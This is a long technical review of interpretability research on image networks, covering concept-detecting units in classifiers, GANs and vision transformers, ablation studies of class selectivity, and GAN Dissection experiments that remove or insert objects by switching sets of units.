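The scene classifiers' training labels didn't name the objects inside a scene, but they carried a good deal of information about them. If airplanes appeared in half of the pictures in the five aviation classes and nowhere else, and all 365 classes were equally large, an aviation label would make an airplane 73 times as likely as in a random picture. The label wouldn't give the airplane's position, but a network that learned to find airplanes would predict the label better. Zhou and colleagues found that the objects with units of their own are largely those that best distinguish one kind of scene from another. So these networks had indirect supervision about objects, through categories that people had devised.

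A GAN receives no labels, and neither of its two networks has to predict a category. However, the people who assembled its training set had already selected pictures of one kind of place, which amounts to giving every photograph the same label, "kitchen". That label can't help the generator distinguish an oven from a sink, since both appear under it, so the distinction has to come from the pictures. The selection does make ovens and sinks common in the training set. The generators that Bau and colleagues trained on other scenes have units that match those scenes. For example, the one for conference rooms has units for seats and separate units for a person's head and body.

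The labels used to train the segmentation network do not affect the generator. The segmentation network learned from thousands of hand-labelled objects, but researchers apply it only after the generator has finished training, and it changes none of the generator's weights. Without it, the table unit would be active in exactly the same places but would have no name.

The GAN is better evidence than the scene classifiers that object units can arise from pictures alone, because the classifiers were trained with scene labels. The classifiers show only that object units can develop without object labels.

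### What the training task contributes

Networks can also learn without human labels by training on tasks whose answers come from the data, which is called self-supervised learning. Zhou and colleagues dissected twelve such networks, eleven based on AlexNet and one on VGG. The training tasks included colouring grey photographs, reassembling shuffled pieces of a picture, filling in missing regions, ordering video frames, and predicting the sound that goes with a frame.

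These networks had many units for textures but relatively few for objects. The object units they did have fit their tasks fairly well. The sound network had some, and Zhou and colleagues suggest that recognising people and cars helps to predict what one will hear. The puzzle network had units for people's heads. Among the networks compared, an AlexNet trained on Places365 had the most unique detectors. Several of the tasks require video, so the networks differed in their training pictures as well as their tasks, and the comparison can't fully separate the effects of the two.

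The colouring network had almost no colour units. Zhou and colleagues take this as a sign that units represent the concepts a network needs for its task. But colour is central to this network's task, which is to output colours. Its input contains no colour, so the result is better evidence that a unit is unlikely to detect something absent from the network's input.

Many object detectors also emerged in a ResNet-18 trained from scratch as part of a captioning system, using photographs with five human captions each. Captions name objects, so this network was given the concepts as words, but not the objects' positions. The captions may explain only part of the result, because the network also had a different architecture from the self-supervised AlexNets, and among the networks tested on scenes, ResNet had more unique detectors than AlexNet. Scene-trained networks had more unique detectors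 than networks of the same design trained on ImageNet's object classes, so direct object labels are clearly not the most important factor.

### When detectors appear, and whether they come back

Zhou and colleagues also dissected a scene-trained AlexNet at many points during its training. Object and part detectors began to appear after about 10,000 of the 300,000 training steps. By then the network had processed 2.56 million images, roughly one pass through the training set. One unit started detecting snowy mountains as early as step 2,446.

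Some units in the last convolutional layer changed from detecting one object to detecting another, but the units did not begin as texture detectors and then become object detectors. Two units first detected roads and later detected cars and airplanes. Cars stand on roads and airplanes on runways, so these units may have switched from detecting an object's surroundings to detecting the object itself, but two cases are too few to establish a pattern.

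To test whether the result depends on chance, the researchers trained the same network three more times from different random starting weights. All three runs had nearly the same accuracy, about 50.0%, and similar numbers of detector units and distinct concepts, though the concepts themselves may have differed between runs.

Changes to the training method made more difference than a new random start:

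| Version of AlexNet | Accuracy on scenes | Effect on detectors |
|---|---|---|
| Three repeat runs | about 50.0% | similar numbers |
| Without dropout, which switches off random units during training | 49.2% | more for textures, fewer for objects |
| With batch normalization, which rescales activations within each batch | 50.5% | far fewer |

The version with batch normalization was slightly more accurate and had far fewer concept detectors, so a network does not need many to classify scenes well. Zhou and colleagues suspect that the rescaling in batch normalization makes it easier for training to mix a layer's units.

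The number of units also matters, up to a point. Removing AlexNet's fully connected layers and widening its last convolutional layer from 256 units to 768 produced units that matched many more different concepts, while the network's accuracy stayed about the same. Going to 1,024 or 2,048 units added little. Either AlexNet can't separate more concepts than that, or separating more would not help it recognise scenes.

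### The same units in different networks

All of these counts rely on a list of concepts that people wrote. *Rosetta Neurons* (2023) avoids this by matching units in one network directly with units in another. The study used eight networks: three GANs and five networks that analyse images, whose training ranged from class labels and captions to tasks without labels. A GAN generated 1,600 images, and the other networks processed them. For unit $u$ in one network and unit $v$ in another, the match is the correlation of their activations over all images $x$ and positions $p$:

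$$\rho(u,v)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{x,p}\frac{a_u(x,p)-\mu_u}{\sigma_u}\cdot\frac{a_v(x,p)-\mu_v}{\sigma_v}$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are each unit's mean and standard deviation, and $N$ is the number of image positions. A pair counts only if each unit is among the five best matches for the other. The study then looked for GAN units with such a partner in each of the other networks, and grouped those that were active in the same places.

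About 50 shared concepts typically emerged for each dataset. For ImageNet's pictures of tench, a kind of fish, they included the fish, a person's head, hand and shirt, and contours, shading and skin tone. Network dissection would miss some of these because its vocabulary doesn't include them. Because the method involves a generator, it can also produce new images that fit a unit's activation. In one case, such images showed that a unit active on red hats responded to the colour red and not to hats.

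The study suggests that networks share these concepts because the concepts are inherent in the visual world. The evidence supports this only in part, because most of the networks were trained on ImageNet and could agree because of what its photographs have in common. A correlation between units can also be misleading about which concept they represent. In both a GAN and a classifier-type network, a unit that appeared to mark dogs' tongues was active where a tongue would normally be, on a dog whose tongue was not visible.

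With many millions of possible pairs, some units will also be each other's best match by chance. Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, checked this with untrained networks. They found very few matches, and the number did not rise steadily with network size. Training therefore produces most of the shared units.

They went on to count shared units in vision models with 80 million to 5 billion parameters. If $x$ is the average number of units in the two networks, the number of shared units $R$ follows

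$$R = c\,x^{\alpha}, \qquad \alpha \approx 0.5 \text{ to } 0.7.$$

Because the exponent is below 1, larger models have more shared units, but these make up a smaller fraction of all units. Over the range that Dravid and colleagues tested, the total grows 15-fold, from 40,000 units to 600,000. The formula gives four to seven times as many shared units, so their fraction of the total falls to between a quarter and a half of its starting value. The shared units in larger models are also more selective, while the other units remain less selective. Experiments that select the best examples therefore describe a minority of a modern network's units, and that fraction shrinks as networks grow.

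*Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) starts from the premise that individual neurons have no standard counterpart in other models. It compares learned dimensions instead, and finds that vision models share a set of interpretable ones. Its premise may be compatible with *Rosetta Neurons*, because most units could lack a counterpart even if a minority have one.

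### Vision transformers and diffusion models

The networks in the early studies are convolutional, so their first layers respond only to small regions of an image and cannot detect a whole bed. Vision transformers cut the image into patches, and every layer can combine information from all of them, so object units could in principle appear in the first layer.

*From Colors to Classes* (Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues, 2025) used CLIP-Dissect to label units in four vision transformers, choosing from 20,000 common English words. It examined 768 units in each of the 12 blocks of every network. Colours were the largest category in the first block and had almost vanished by the last. Textures and materials were most common in the early and middle blocks, and objects and natural things, such as animals and plants, were most common in the late ones. A convolutional ResNet-50 showed much the same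 order, so the transformers' small patches are not the only reason simple concepts come first. Early blocks had fewer than 100 different labels, partly because many units shared one (19 units in the first block of one network were labelled "green"). Late blocks had about twice as many different labels.

The four transformers share an architecture but were trained differently, so they isolate the effect of the training method better than the older self-supervised networks do. However, the transformers' training images also differ.

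| Network | What it learns from | What stood out in its units |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised ViT | human category labels | the most different concepts |
| DINOv2 | unlabelled images, with targets produced by a network | a steep rise in object units in the last block |
| MAE | reconstructing hidden parts of images | the fewest concepts, and many textures in the middle blocks |
| CLIP | images with captions from the internet | about a quarter of units in late blocks labelled with activities |

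Many late units in DINOv2, which was trained on 142 million images without labels, received object or animal names. Older work had found few object units in networks trained without human labels. Dorszewski and colleagues suggest that CLIP has so many activity units because captions often describe what people are doing.

These results show which kinds of concept the units detect, but they can't be used to compare how many units in each network have a clear meaning. Dorszewski and colleagues kept only the units whose label fitted better than the average for their block, so they kept about 40% of the units in every block of every network. A fixed threshold would have given DINOv2 more concepts than the others. CLIP-Dissect also ignores where in the image a unit is active, so its labels are tested differently from those of network dissection, which uses IoU.

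A single label may not be enough for these units either. *DUNE* (2026) groups the images that activate each DINOv2 unit and finds one theme for some units and as many as eight for others. In *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025), raters who did not know which was which found that, in every layer, learned directions were easier to interpret than single units.

Diffusion models, which have largely replaced GANs as image generators, are harder to study in this way. They start from random noise and remove it in many steps, running the same network each time. *Rosetta Neurons* reports that its matching method failed on them. It speculates that the partly finished image entering each step determines the result more than any unit does, so units modify an image rather than create it.

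Dravid and colleagues have since found shared units in diffusion transformers that produce an image in a single step. This fits the explanation, because a one-step model has no partly finished image to work from, but the newer models also differ in architecture. They were not free of labels either, since the study gave the generator ImageNet's class labels to produce its 50,000 test images.

In diffusion models, which generate an image over many steps, the evidence concerns learned directions rather than single units. *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models* (2025) used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a layer's activations as a few active items from a large dictionary. Most of the items it examined are active over one coherent region, such as the food in a bowl, and several often cover the same region. Their outlines match the final image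 more closely as the noise disappears. Other items are active across the whole image and may represent its style or setting, though the paper also raises the possibility that some are by-products of the autoencoder's training.

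## What concept detectors do in a classifier

A unit's match with a concept leaves open what the later layers do with its activation. Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, describe this gap with two terms from neuroscience. A unit's receptive field is what it responds to in the input, and its projective field is its effect on the output. The two combine into the unit's contribution to the score $y$ of some class. In its simplest form, this is the activation multiplied by the rate at which the score changes with it:

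$$c_u = a_u \cdot \frac{\partial y}{\partial a_u}$$

A high IoU depends only on the first factor. The second can be zero, and if it is negative, a strong activation counts against the class. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, likewise urge caution about drawing conclusions from the presence of information in a network.

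Ablation tests use by measuring how much accuracy the network loses without the unit. Let $\Delta_u(k)$ be the drop in accuracy on class $k$. If all $K$ classes have equally many test images, the drop in overall accuracy is the average

$$\Delta_u = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\Delta_u(k).$$

Two papers from 2018 reached conclusions that seem to conflict, mainly because one looked at the average and the other at its terms.

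### Class-selective units and overall accuracy

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, asked whether units that respond mainly to one class matter more than other units. For each unit, they computed its average activation on the test images of every class. With $\mu_{\max}$ for the highest of these averages and $\mu_{\text{rest}}$ for the mean over all the other classes, their index is

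$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\mu_{\max}-\mu_{\text{rest}}}{\mu_{\max}+\mu_{\text{rest}}}.$$

It is 0 for a unit with the same average on every class and 1 for a unit that is active on only one.

They studied a small fully connected network for handwritten digits, an 11-layer convolutional network for CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) and a 50-layer network for ImageNet. In each network, they zeroed one unit at a time and recorded how this changed the loss (the error measure that training minimises) on the test images.

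A unit's selectivity hardly predicted how much harm removing it did. In the digit network, the rank correlation between the two was 0.095, and many highly selective units had almost no effect. In the CIFAR-10 network it was −0.428, so more selective units tended to matter less. Most of that correlation came from early layers, and later layers showed no relationship. In the ImageNet network, removing selective units did no more harm than removing others.

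Morcos and colleagues trained 200 networks of the same design on CIFAR-10 and removed units from each in random order. The five networks that did best on new images withstood the removals better than the five that did worst. Networks trained on shuffled labels, which they can only memorise, were also more fragile than those trained on correct labels. Networks that do well on new images apparently depend little on any single unit. Morcos and colleagues suggested that highly selective units might even be harmful, and that methods based on studying them could mislead.

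However, a unit can match a concept without being highly selective for one class. A CIFAR-10 unit that was equally active on cats, deer, dogs and horses and silent on the other six classes would be an excellent detector of four-legged mammals, but its class selectivity index would be only 0.5. Morcos and colleagues repeated the analysis with mutual information, on which such a unit would score higher, and got similar results. But mutual information was still measured with respect to the classes, and they said they had not measured selectivity for other features.

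### Damage to single classes

Three months later, Zhou, Sun and colleagues replied in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*. They used AlexNet and ResNet-18, each trained on ImageNet and on Places, and measured how much removing a unit lowered accuracy on each class. One unit in the last convolutional layer of the scene-trained AlexNet responds to beds. Removing it lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 points on youth hostels and 15 on bedrooms. Removing a waterfall unit lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points. With 365 classes, a 50-point loss on one class lowers the average by only 0.14 points, so it would almost certainly go unnoticed in a study of overall accuracy.

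For more than half of the units in that layer, removing the unit lowers accuracy on at least one class by more than 10 points. That figure is inflated, because the worst of 365 results will look bad even if a unit has only a slight, unfocused effect. For comparison, Zhou and colleagues rotated the layer's axes at random, removed one rotated axis at a time, and again recorded the worst-hit class. The losses were smaller than for real units, so picking the worst class can't explain the whole drop.

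Zhou and colleagues also confirmed the earlier finding. Removing a more selective unit lowered overall accuracy less but lowered accuracy on the worst-hit class more. The two papers agree about the measurements but differ over which kind of importance counts. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) found some units that matter to most classes, some that matter to particular classes, and some that hardly matter at all.

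Removing a single unit may also understate the combined effect of a few units. For each class, Zhou and colleagues removed units one after another, always choosing the one whose removal lowered accuracy on that class most. Removing the first five lowered the class's accuracy by 28 points on average, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40. Removing units in random order made almost no difference.

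Freiesleben puts the average loss of class accuracy at around 8%, treats the waterfall result as an extreme case, and infers that removing all 37 of ResNet's airplane units would probably only slightly reduce its ability to detect airplanes. The successive removals suggest that losses add up faster than he assumes. But they don't test his guess directly, because Zhou and colleagues chose units by the damage their removal caused, not by a shared label.

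### Ski resorts

In the best-known experiment of this kind, Bau and colleagues (2020) studied the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of a VGG-16 scene classifier. For each class, they ranked the units by how much removing each one alone lowered accuracy on training images. They then removed sets of units, without retraining the network, and measured the effect on images it had not seen. The four most important units for ski resorts were labeled snow, mountain, house and tree.

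| Units remaining in the layer | Ski resort against all other scenes (chance 50%) | Choice among 365 scenes (chance 0.27%) |
|---|---|---|
| all 512 | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| all but the 4 most important | 64.0% | – |
| all but the 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| only the 20 most important | 77.7% | 2.1% |

The result for ski resorts is typical. When Bau and colleagues removed each class's own 20 most important units, accuracy on that class fell to an average of 53.0%. Removing the other 492 units instead lowered it by an average of only 3.6 points.

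The two columns of percentages measure different things. The left one comes from a balanced two-way test, in which ski resorts and everything else count equally, so a network that always gives the same answer scores 50%. The study's main text does not specify how 365 class scores become a yes or a no. If the answer is yes whenever "ski resort" gets the highest score, and the network hardly ever gives a wrong yes, then 81.4% means that it recognises about 63% of ski resorts, because the score is roughly the average of 63% and the nearly 100% of other scenes it classifies correctly. Under the same assumptions, 64.0% means about 28% and 53.5% means about 7%, so recognition of ski resorts falls more steeply than the balanced figures suggest.

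The 77.7% is harder to interpret, because a network that has lost 96% of a layer may often mistake other scenes for ski resorts. A network that recognised 80% of ski resorts and also called a quarter of all other scenes ski resorts would score about the same. The validation set has 100 images for each class, so this network would label about 9,100 images "ski resort" wrongly and 80 correctly. An accuracy of 2.1% over all classes is consistent with such errors. The 20 units carry enough information to separate ski resorts from the average scene, which is much easier than picking the right class out of 365, because most scenes look nothing like a ski resort.

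The 20 units also help classify other scenes. The fall in accuracy from 53.3% to 52.6% on 36,500 validation images means about 255 additional errors. Only 100 of the images show ski resorts, so at least 150 of those errors must involve other scenes. Some sharing is unavoidable, because listing 20 units for each of the 365 classes makes 7,300 entries, and there are only 512 units. The average unit is therefore on 14 lists. Bau and colleagues describe the layer as supporting each class with a different combination of units, which fits these figures better than the idea of a separate group of units for ski resorts.

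### Concept match and adversarial images

In the same study, Bau and colleagues compared each unit's IoU with the number of classes for which it was among the four most important units. Units important to many classes matched concepts better, with higher IoU scores, than units important to one class or none. One would expect this if the matched concepts are useful. Snow, for example, occurs in many kinds of scene, so a unit that responds to it can support several classes. In their 2018 reply, Zhou and colleagues had found something similar in AlexNet, where a unit's match with a concept correlated with damage to its worst-hit class, but less closely than class selectivity did. They took this to mean that units that match concepts spread their contributions over many classes.

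How common a concept is could explain part of the relationship between how well a unit matches a concept and how useful the unit is. A unit's fixed firing area limits the IoU it can reach for a rare concept. Common objects avoid this limit, and they also occur in more types of scene. Units for common objects would then tend to score higher on both measures even if a good match did not itself make a unit more useful.

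Bau and colleagues also examined adversarial images, which are pictures altered too slightly for people to notice, but in a way calculated to make a network misclassify them. In their example, the network correctly classified a picture of a ski resort but labeled the altered version a bedroom. Activations fell in the units for snow, mountains, houses and trees, and rose in units for beds, people's heads and sofas. Across 1,000 images altered to be mistaken for various target classes, the units whose activations changed most were the ones most important to the original class and the target class.

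This is useful support for the importance ranking, because an adversarial image changes activations through the pixels rather than by forcing units to fixed values. It is not very surprising, though, since an attack has to alter the class scores with as small a change as possible, and changing the units that most affect those scores is an efficient way to do it. The result is mixed evidence about whether units carry meaning. The snow unit's activation fell although the snow was still in the picture, and the bed unit's activation rose although there was no bed. On these images the units stopped matching their concepts, but the network used them as before.

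### Objections to ablation

Forcing a unit to zero may put the network in a state that no image would produce. This is a moderate concern for a single unit in these classifiers. Negative values become zero after each layer anyway, so a unit for snow is probably near zero on most pictures of kitchens. Morcos and colleagues also tried fixing each unit at its average activation and found that this did more damage than setting it to zero. On a kitchen picture, the average value amounts to a faint trace of snow everywhere. The concern grows with the number of units removed. No photograph sets 492 of 512 units to zero at once, so the concern applies more to the experiment that keeps only 20 units than to the one that removes four.

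Removing a single unit can also mislead because other units can compensate for it. If two units carry the same signal and either is enough, removing either one alone changes nothing, and the experimenter will wrongly conclude that neither matters. AlexNet's six lamp units could easily compensate for one another in this way. *Selectivity considered harmful* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) makes redundancy one of its main objections to ablating single units. It also reports that Amjad and colleagues found selective units to be of some benefit when they removed many units together, but not when they removed them one at a time.

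Later layers can also make up for a missing component. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that the components that do this in language models respond all the time, in proportion to how far their input moves from its usual value, rather than switching on to repair damage, as researchers had assumed. If so, zeroing a component, setting it to its average and replacing its value with one from another input are larger or smaller doses of the same disturbance, and a single deletion measures the response to only one dose. Image classifiers may not behave this way, but plotting damage against dose would be informative there too.

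A large drop in accuracy after a unit is ablated is good evidence that the network was using it. Redundancy and compensation both make a unit look less important than it is, so a small drop is poor evidence that the network wasn't using it.

Even a large drop in accuracy does not confirm a unit's label. If the "snow" unit actually responded to bright, smooth surfaces, removing it would still lower accuracy on ski resorts, and "snow" would still look like a sensible explanation. The labels in the ski-resort experiment are also easy to accept in hindsight. "Snow" and "mountain" are convincing, but few readers would have objected if the third unit had been labelled "person" or "sky" instead of "house". In an example from Zhou and colleagues, the damage suggests a different label. Judging by the images that activated it most, a unit in an ImageNet-trained AlexNet seemed to respond to trade signs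 on a white background, but removing it mainly lowered accuracy on ambulances, tow trucks and pop bottles. All three often carry lettering, so the unit may supply information about lettering to the later layers.

Freiesleben requires that removing a unit should damage the network's handling of the concept. This is hard to test in a scene classifier, which has no output for trees. One could compare accuracy on ski resort images with and without visible trees, since removing a true tree unit should mainly affect the images with trees. Accuracy over the whole class can't show this difference because it combines both groups.

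The best evidence on this point in the 2018 reply is a prediction test. Zhou and colleagues trained five copies of AlexNet from different random starting weights. They used three copies to fit a simple classifier that takes a unit's IoU with each of about 1,200 concepts and predicts which scene class will be harmed most when the unit is removed. On units from the other two copies, 38.67% of its predictions were right. Uniform guessing among the 365 classes would be right 0.27% of the time, although always naming the class that is harmed most often would be a fairer baseline and would do better than that. The concepts a unit matches therefore partly predict which class its removal harms most, even in networks that weren't used to fit the classifier.

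### Training with less selectivity, or more

Ablation can show that a finished network uses a unit. It can't show that the network needed to learn such units, because training took place with the unit present and the other weights adapted to it. Leavitt and Morcos therefore intervened during training. They added the average selectivity index of all units, $\mu_{SI}$, to the quantity that training minimises:

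$$\text{loss} = \text{classification error} - \alpha\,\mu_{SI}.$$

A negative $\alpha$ penalises selective units and a positive one rewards them. Leavitt and Morcos trained 20 networks for each setting.

Suppressing selectivity did little harm to accuracy and sometimes improved it. A ResNet-18 trained on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, normally had a mean selectivity of 0.35 and an accuracy of 51.57%. Its accuracy rose to 53.60% when selectivity was reduced to 0.22, and was about normal again at 0.12. In a ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10, reducing selectivity by a factor of 2.5 had no effect on accuracy, and reducing it by a factor of 20 lowered accuracy by about 2 points. Promoting selectivity lowered accuracy even at the smallest setting. At the strong setting of $\alpha = 5$, accuracy on Tiny ImageNet was about 25%.

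The penalty might only move selectivity from single units to combinations of them. To check this, Leavitt and Morcos searched each layer for the weighted combination of units with the highest selectivity. Stronger suppression lowered this maximum in all but the last two convolutional layers, so selectivity had not simply moved to combinations in the earlier layers. In the last two, the maximum stayed about the same. Most of the object detectors in the 2020 study's classifier are near the end of the network, so the check is least reassuring for the layers that matter most here.

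*Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) concludes that class selectivity in single neurons may mislead anyone trying to understand how a network functions. The experiment doesn't fully support so broad a conclusion. A network can do without selective units if its training discourages them, but a normally trained network may still depend on the ones it has. The results also cover only selectivity for classes, in convolutional networks that classify small photographs. A penalty on class selectivity need not remove a unit that detects snow and serves several classes.

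Selectivity may matter more at some stages of training than at others. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) reports that selectivity is important for learning in the first passes through the data. It also describes a follow-up by Leavitt and Morcos, in which promoting selectivity made networks more robust to adversarial attacks and reducing it made them more robust to natural disturbances.

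Training also affects which layer contains the class-specific units. Zhou and colleagues trained a version of AlexNet with a random half of the units in its last convolutional layer switched off at each step. Removing a single unit from that layer after training did much less damage to any class than it did in the original network, while removing one from the layer below did more. Class-specific information had partly moved to the lower layer, and the network was 2 points less accurate.

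### Ablation since 2025

Recent studies mostly remove groups of units. Melander and colleagues studied a ResNet-50, an older design, trained on ImageNet. They calculated how much each channel contributed to the highest class score on 50,000 images, using the product described at the start of this section but averaging the gradient over ten steps. They then used a sparse autoencoder to find groups of channels that tend to contribute together, and selected the groups most closely associated with each class. For the class "black widow", removing 2% of the channels greatly reduced accuracy on that class but had little effect on other classes. When they kept only the selected channels, the network could still classify black widows but little else.

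They repeated this for all 1,000 classes and compared it with choosing channels from groups based on activations. The groups based on contributions identified the necessary channels more reliably, and removing fewer channels was enough to eliminate a class. The comparison directly measures the difference between the channels that respond to a class and those the network uses to recognise it. For example, the network doesn't need some of the channels that are active on black widows to recognise them.

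Vision transformers show a similar concentration. *Discovering Influential Neuron Path in Vision Transformers* (2025) ranks neurons by their influence, protects between 1 and 50 of them in each layer and zeroes a random share of the rest. It concludes that most neurons are redundant and that a small subset significantly affects accuracy. *Granular Concept Circuits* (2025) traces sets of connected units that belong to a concept. Removing these sets from vision transformers lowered accuracy by 33.85 points, compared with 0.81 points for the same number of randomly chosen units. Random units are a weak baseline, as the 2018 experiments had already shown, and neither result establishes what any single unit does.

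In all of these studies, researchers selected units for their effect on the output or their place in a circuit. *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model* (2026) instead selects units by what they respond to, which is closer to what Freiesleben asks for. Its model arranges units on a sheet, where those that respond to faces form a region. Suppressing the most face-selective 10% of them impaired face recognition, and the study reports that the rest of the sheet did not make up for the loss. Driving 15% of the face-selective units made the model report a face for nearly every picture. What the units responded to therefore predicted how the model used them, both when they were suppressed and when they were driven. However, this result is for a cluster of units in a model whose layout favours clusters, not for a single unit in an ordinary classifier.

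## What concept units do in a GAN

Researchers can see the effect of ablating a generator's units in the images it produces. If the units labeled "tree" in a church generator produce trees, zeroing them should remove the trees and leave the church standing. In *GAN Dissection*, Bau and colleagues turned this idea into a measurement that needs no human judge.

### The average causal effect

The measurement compares two altered versions of the same image, one after ablating a set of units $U$ at positions $P$ and one after inserting them there at $k$, their average level where the concept occurs. A segmentation network then marks the concept in both images. If $s_c(x)$ is 1 where image $x$ shows concept $c$ and 0 elsewhere, the average causal effect is

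$$\delta_{U\to c} = \mathbb{E}_{z,P}\big[s_c(x_{\text{inserted}})\big] - \mathbb{E}_{z,P}\big[s_c(x_{\text{ablated}})\big],$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ averages over random vectors $z$ and positions $P$. Bau and colleagues also divide by the concept's usual share of the image, so that they can compare rare concepts with common ones.

Suppose trees usually cover 10% of the image, 4% after ablation and 25% after insertion. The effect is 0.25 − 0.04 = 0.21, or 2.1 after dividing by the usual coverage of 0.10. Units that can add trees but not remove them could get the same score, with 10% coverage after ablation and 31% after insertion, so it helps to look at the ablation and insertion results separately.

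The formula applies to a single unit as well as to a set, but Bau and colleagues found that objects tend to depend on more than one unit. They therefore had to search for sets, and a layer of 512 units has about $4 \times 10^{35}$ different sets of 20. Instead of trying them one by one, they gave every unit $u$ a weight $\alpha_u$ between 0 and 1 that determines how far the intervention goes. At the chosen positions,

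$$x_{\text{ablated}} = f\big((1-\alpha)\odot r\big), \qquad x_{\text{inserted}} = f\big(\alpha\odot k + (1-\alpha)\odot r\big),$$

where $\odot$ multiplies unit by unit. A weight of 0 leaves the unit alone, a weight of 1 replaces its activation completely, and a weight of 0.5 goes halfway. The effect now changes smoothly with the weights, so gradient descent can look for the best ones:

$$\alpha^* = \arg\min_{\alpha}\big(-\delta_{\alpha\to c} + \lambda\lVert\alpha\rVert_2\big).$$

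The first term rewards a large effect. The second, scaled by $\lambda$, penalises large weights, which discourages intervening on every unit. Each unit's weight starts in proportion to its IoU with the concept. Random positions would give the search little information about a rare object such as a door, so half of the training positions come from places where the concept is present. The other half come from places where it is absent but would appear if all the layer's units took their values from $k$.

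After the search, Bau and colleagues keep the 20 largest weights and set the others to zero. They chose 20 to compare concepts and generators on equal terms, not because they found that a concept needs 20 units.

Their 2020 study replaced the search with the 20 units that had the highest IoU. *GAN Dissection* reports a stronger effect with the optimised ranking, but the simpler choice is a better test of the labels. A search for units that affect trees will find some if they exist, whether or not they match trees. If units chosen only because they match trees also affect trees, then the match has predicted how the GAN uses them.

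### Trees, and the walls behind them

In the 2020 study, Bau and colleagues took layer4 of a church generator and ablated the 20 units that best matched trees, about 4% of the layer. Across 10,000 generated images, the number of tree pixels fell by 53.3%. Trees became fewer and smaller, but buildings stayed as they were and the images looked about as realistic as before.

Some objects are harder to remove. In a generator of conference rooms, ablating 20 units per concept removed most of the people, curtains and windows but only thinned out the tables and chairs. Bau and colleagues hypothesise that chairs are hard to remove because they define a conference room, so the generator has learned little ability to leave them out.

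The altered picture showed walls and windows where a tree had covered part of a church. Bau and colleagues infer that the generator had computed more of the building than the visible image required, and so has learned a structured model of the scene, not just a summary of visible pixels. On the project's website, they contrast composing a scene from known objects with replaying a memorised image, and take their results as evidence for some composition.

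The walls that appear when the tree units are set to zero are evidence against simple replay, since a stored photograph of a church behind a tree doesn't show the wall the tree hides. But those walls may not have existed in the network before the ablation. The later layers turn whatever activations they receive into a picture, and they have learned from over a million photographs how churches usually continue. Without the tree units, they receive activations for a church with something missing at one side. They could then be filling the gap, much as photo-editing software fills in the background after someone deletes a lamp post.

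Both explanations require the generator to have learned a good deal about buildings, but only the first involves a representation of things hidden from view. One test would be whether units for walls and windows are already active where the trees appear in the unaltered run. Another would be to remove the same tree twice, using two non-overlapping sets of units. If the same window appeared both times, it would be less likely to be a by-product of one particular ablation.

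### Doors

Bau and colleagues also tested whether activating units adds objects to an image. They took the 20 units in the church generator that best match doors and set them to high values at one position of the 8 by 8 map at a time. Repeating this for every position in 10,000 images gave 640,000 insertions. They then used the segmentation network to count the new door pixels.

Doors appeared readily on buildings, especially where there was already a window, and almost never in trees or in the sky. The same intervention produced doors whose size, style and alignment suited the building, so a stone wall might get a heavy door facing left and a hut a small one facing right. Where a door already existed, the intervention could enlarge it. The 20 units therefore contribute something closer to an instruction to put a door here than a picture of a door, and the rest of the network determines what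 the door looks like.

Part of the contrast between walls and sky could come from the segmentation network, which was trained on photographs and might not recognise a door among clouds. Measuring inside the generator avoids this problem. Bau and colleagues inserted door units at single positions in layer4 and recorded how much every channel in the later layers changed, relative to its usual magnitude. The change grew from layer to layer and peaked at layer12. At layer14 it was larger around buildings than around trees and sky, so the generator itself responds differently in the two cases.

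Bau and colleagues describe this as a veto by later layers but leave open how those layers suppress the signal. "Veto" may suggest a more specific mechanism than the evidence supports. A door might simply need signals beyond its 20 units, such as those for a wall at and around the same position, which are absent in the sky. There is a hint of this in the search procedure for the weights, which keeps only those empty positions where a door would appear if all 512 units took their door values. This selection would be pointless if doors then appeared everywhere, so at some positions setting all 512 units is apparently not enough, and the neighbouring positions must matter.

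### Painting with sets of units

Bau and colleagues built a painting program that uses these interventions. A user picks a concept such as "door", "brick" or "dome" and draws over a generated church. The program switches the concept's 20 units on under the brush, or off if the user is erasing, and the later layers redraw the picture. In one example, a user paints a dome over a steeple, and the generator replaces the steeple with a dome that fits the rest of the church. Bau and colleagues warn on the project's website that the program does not always do what the user wants, because objects appear only in suitable places.

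The same website captions pictures of single units with phrases such as "draws trees" for unit 365 and "draws domes" for unit 43. The interventions support a weaker claim, because every button, and every removal and insertion described above, uses 20 units together. The units in such a set jointly affect one kind of object, but this doesn't show that any of them has that effect alone, or that the set is complete. Removing the 20 tree units leaves nearly half of the tree area in place, and the kitchen generator can draw a window while its best-documented window unit is inactive.

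### Units that cause defects

GANs sometimes produce pictures with obvious faults, such as smears or patches of meaningless texture. To find the units responsible, Bau and colleagues took a sample of 1,000 images, looked at the ten that most activated each unit of layer4, and noted the units whose images had visible defects. They found 20 such units among 512 in about ten minutes.

Ablating the 20 units lowered the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) from 43.16 to 27.14, while ablating 20 random units left it at 43.17. FID compares the statistics of generated images with those of real photographs, and lower values are better. Human raters preferred the repaired image to the original 72.4% of the time, compared with 49.9% for images made after ablating random units.

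Bau and colleagues selected the 10,000 generated images in this test because they strongly activated the 20 units, so these images had the most room for improvement. The 16-point fall therefore measures the repair of bad images, not an improvement in the generator's average output. In *On the Units of GANs*, Bau and colleagues report different figures for what appears to be the same experiment, a fall from 52.87 to 32.11. The proportional fall is similar, at 39% instead of 37%.

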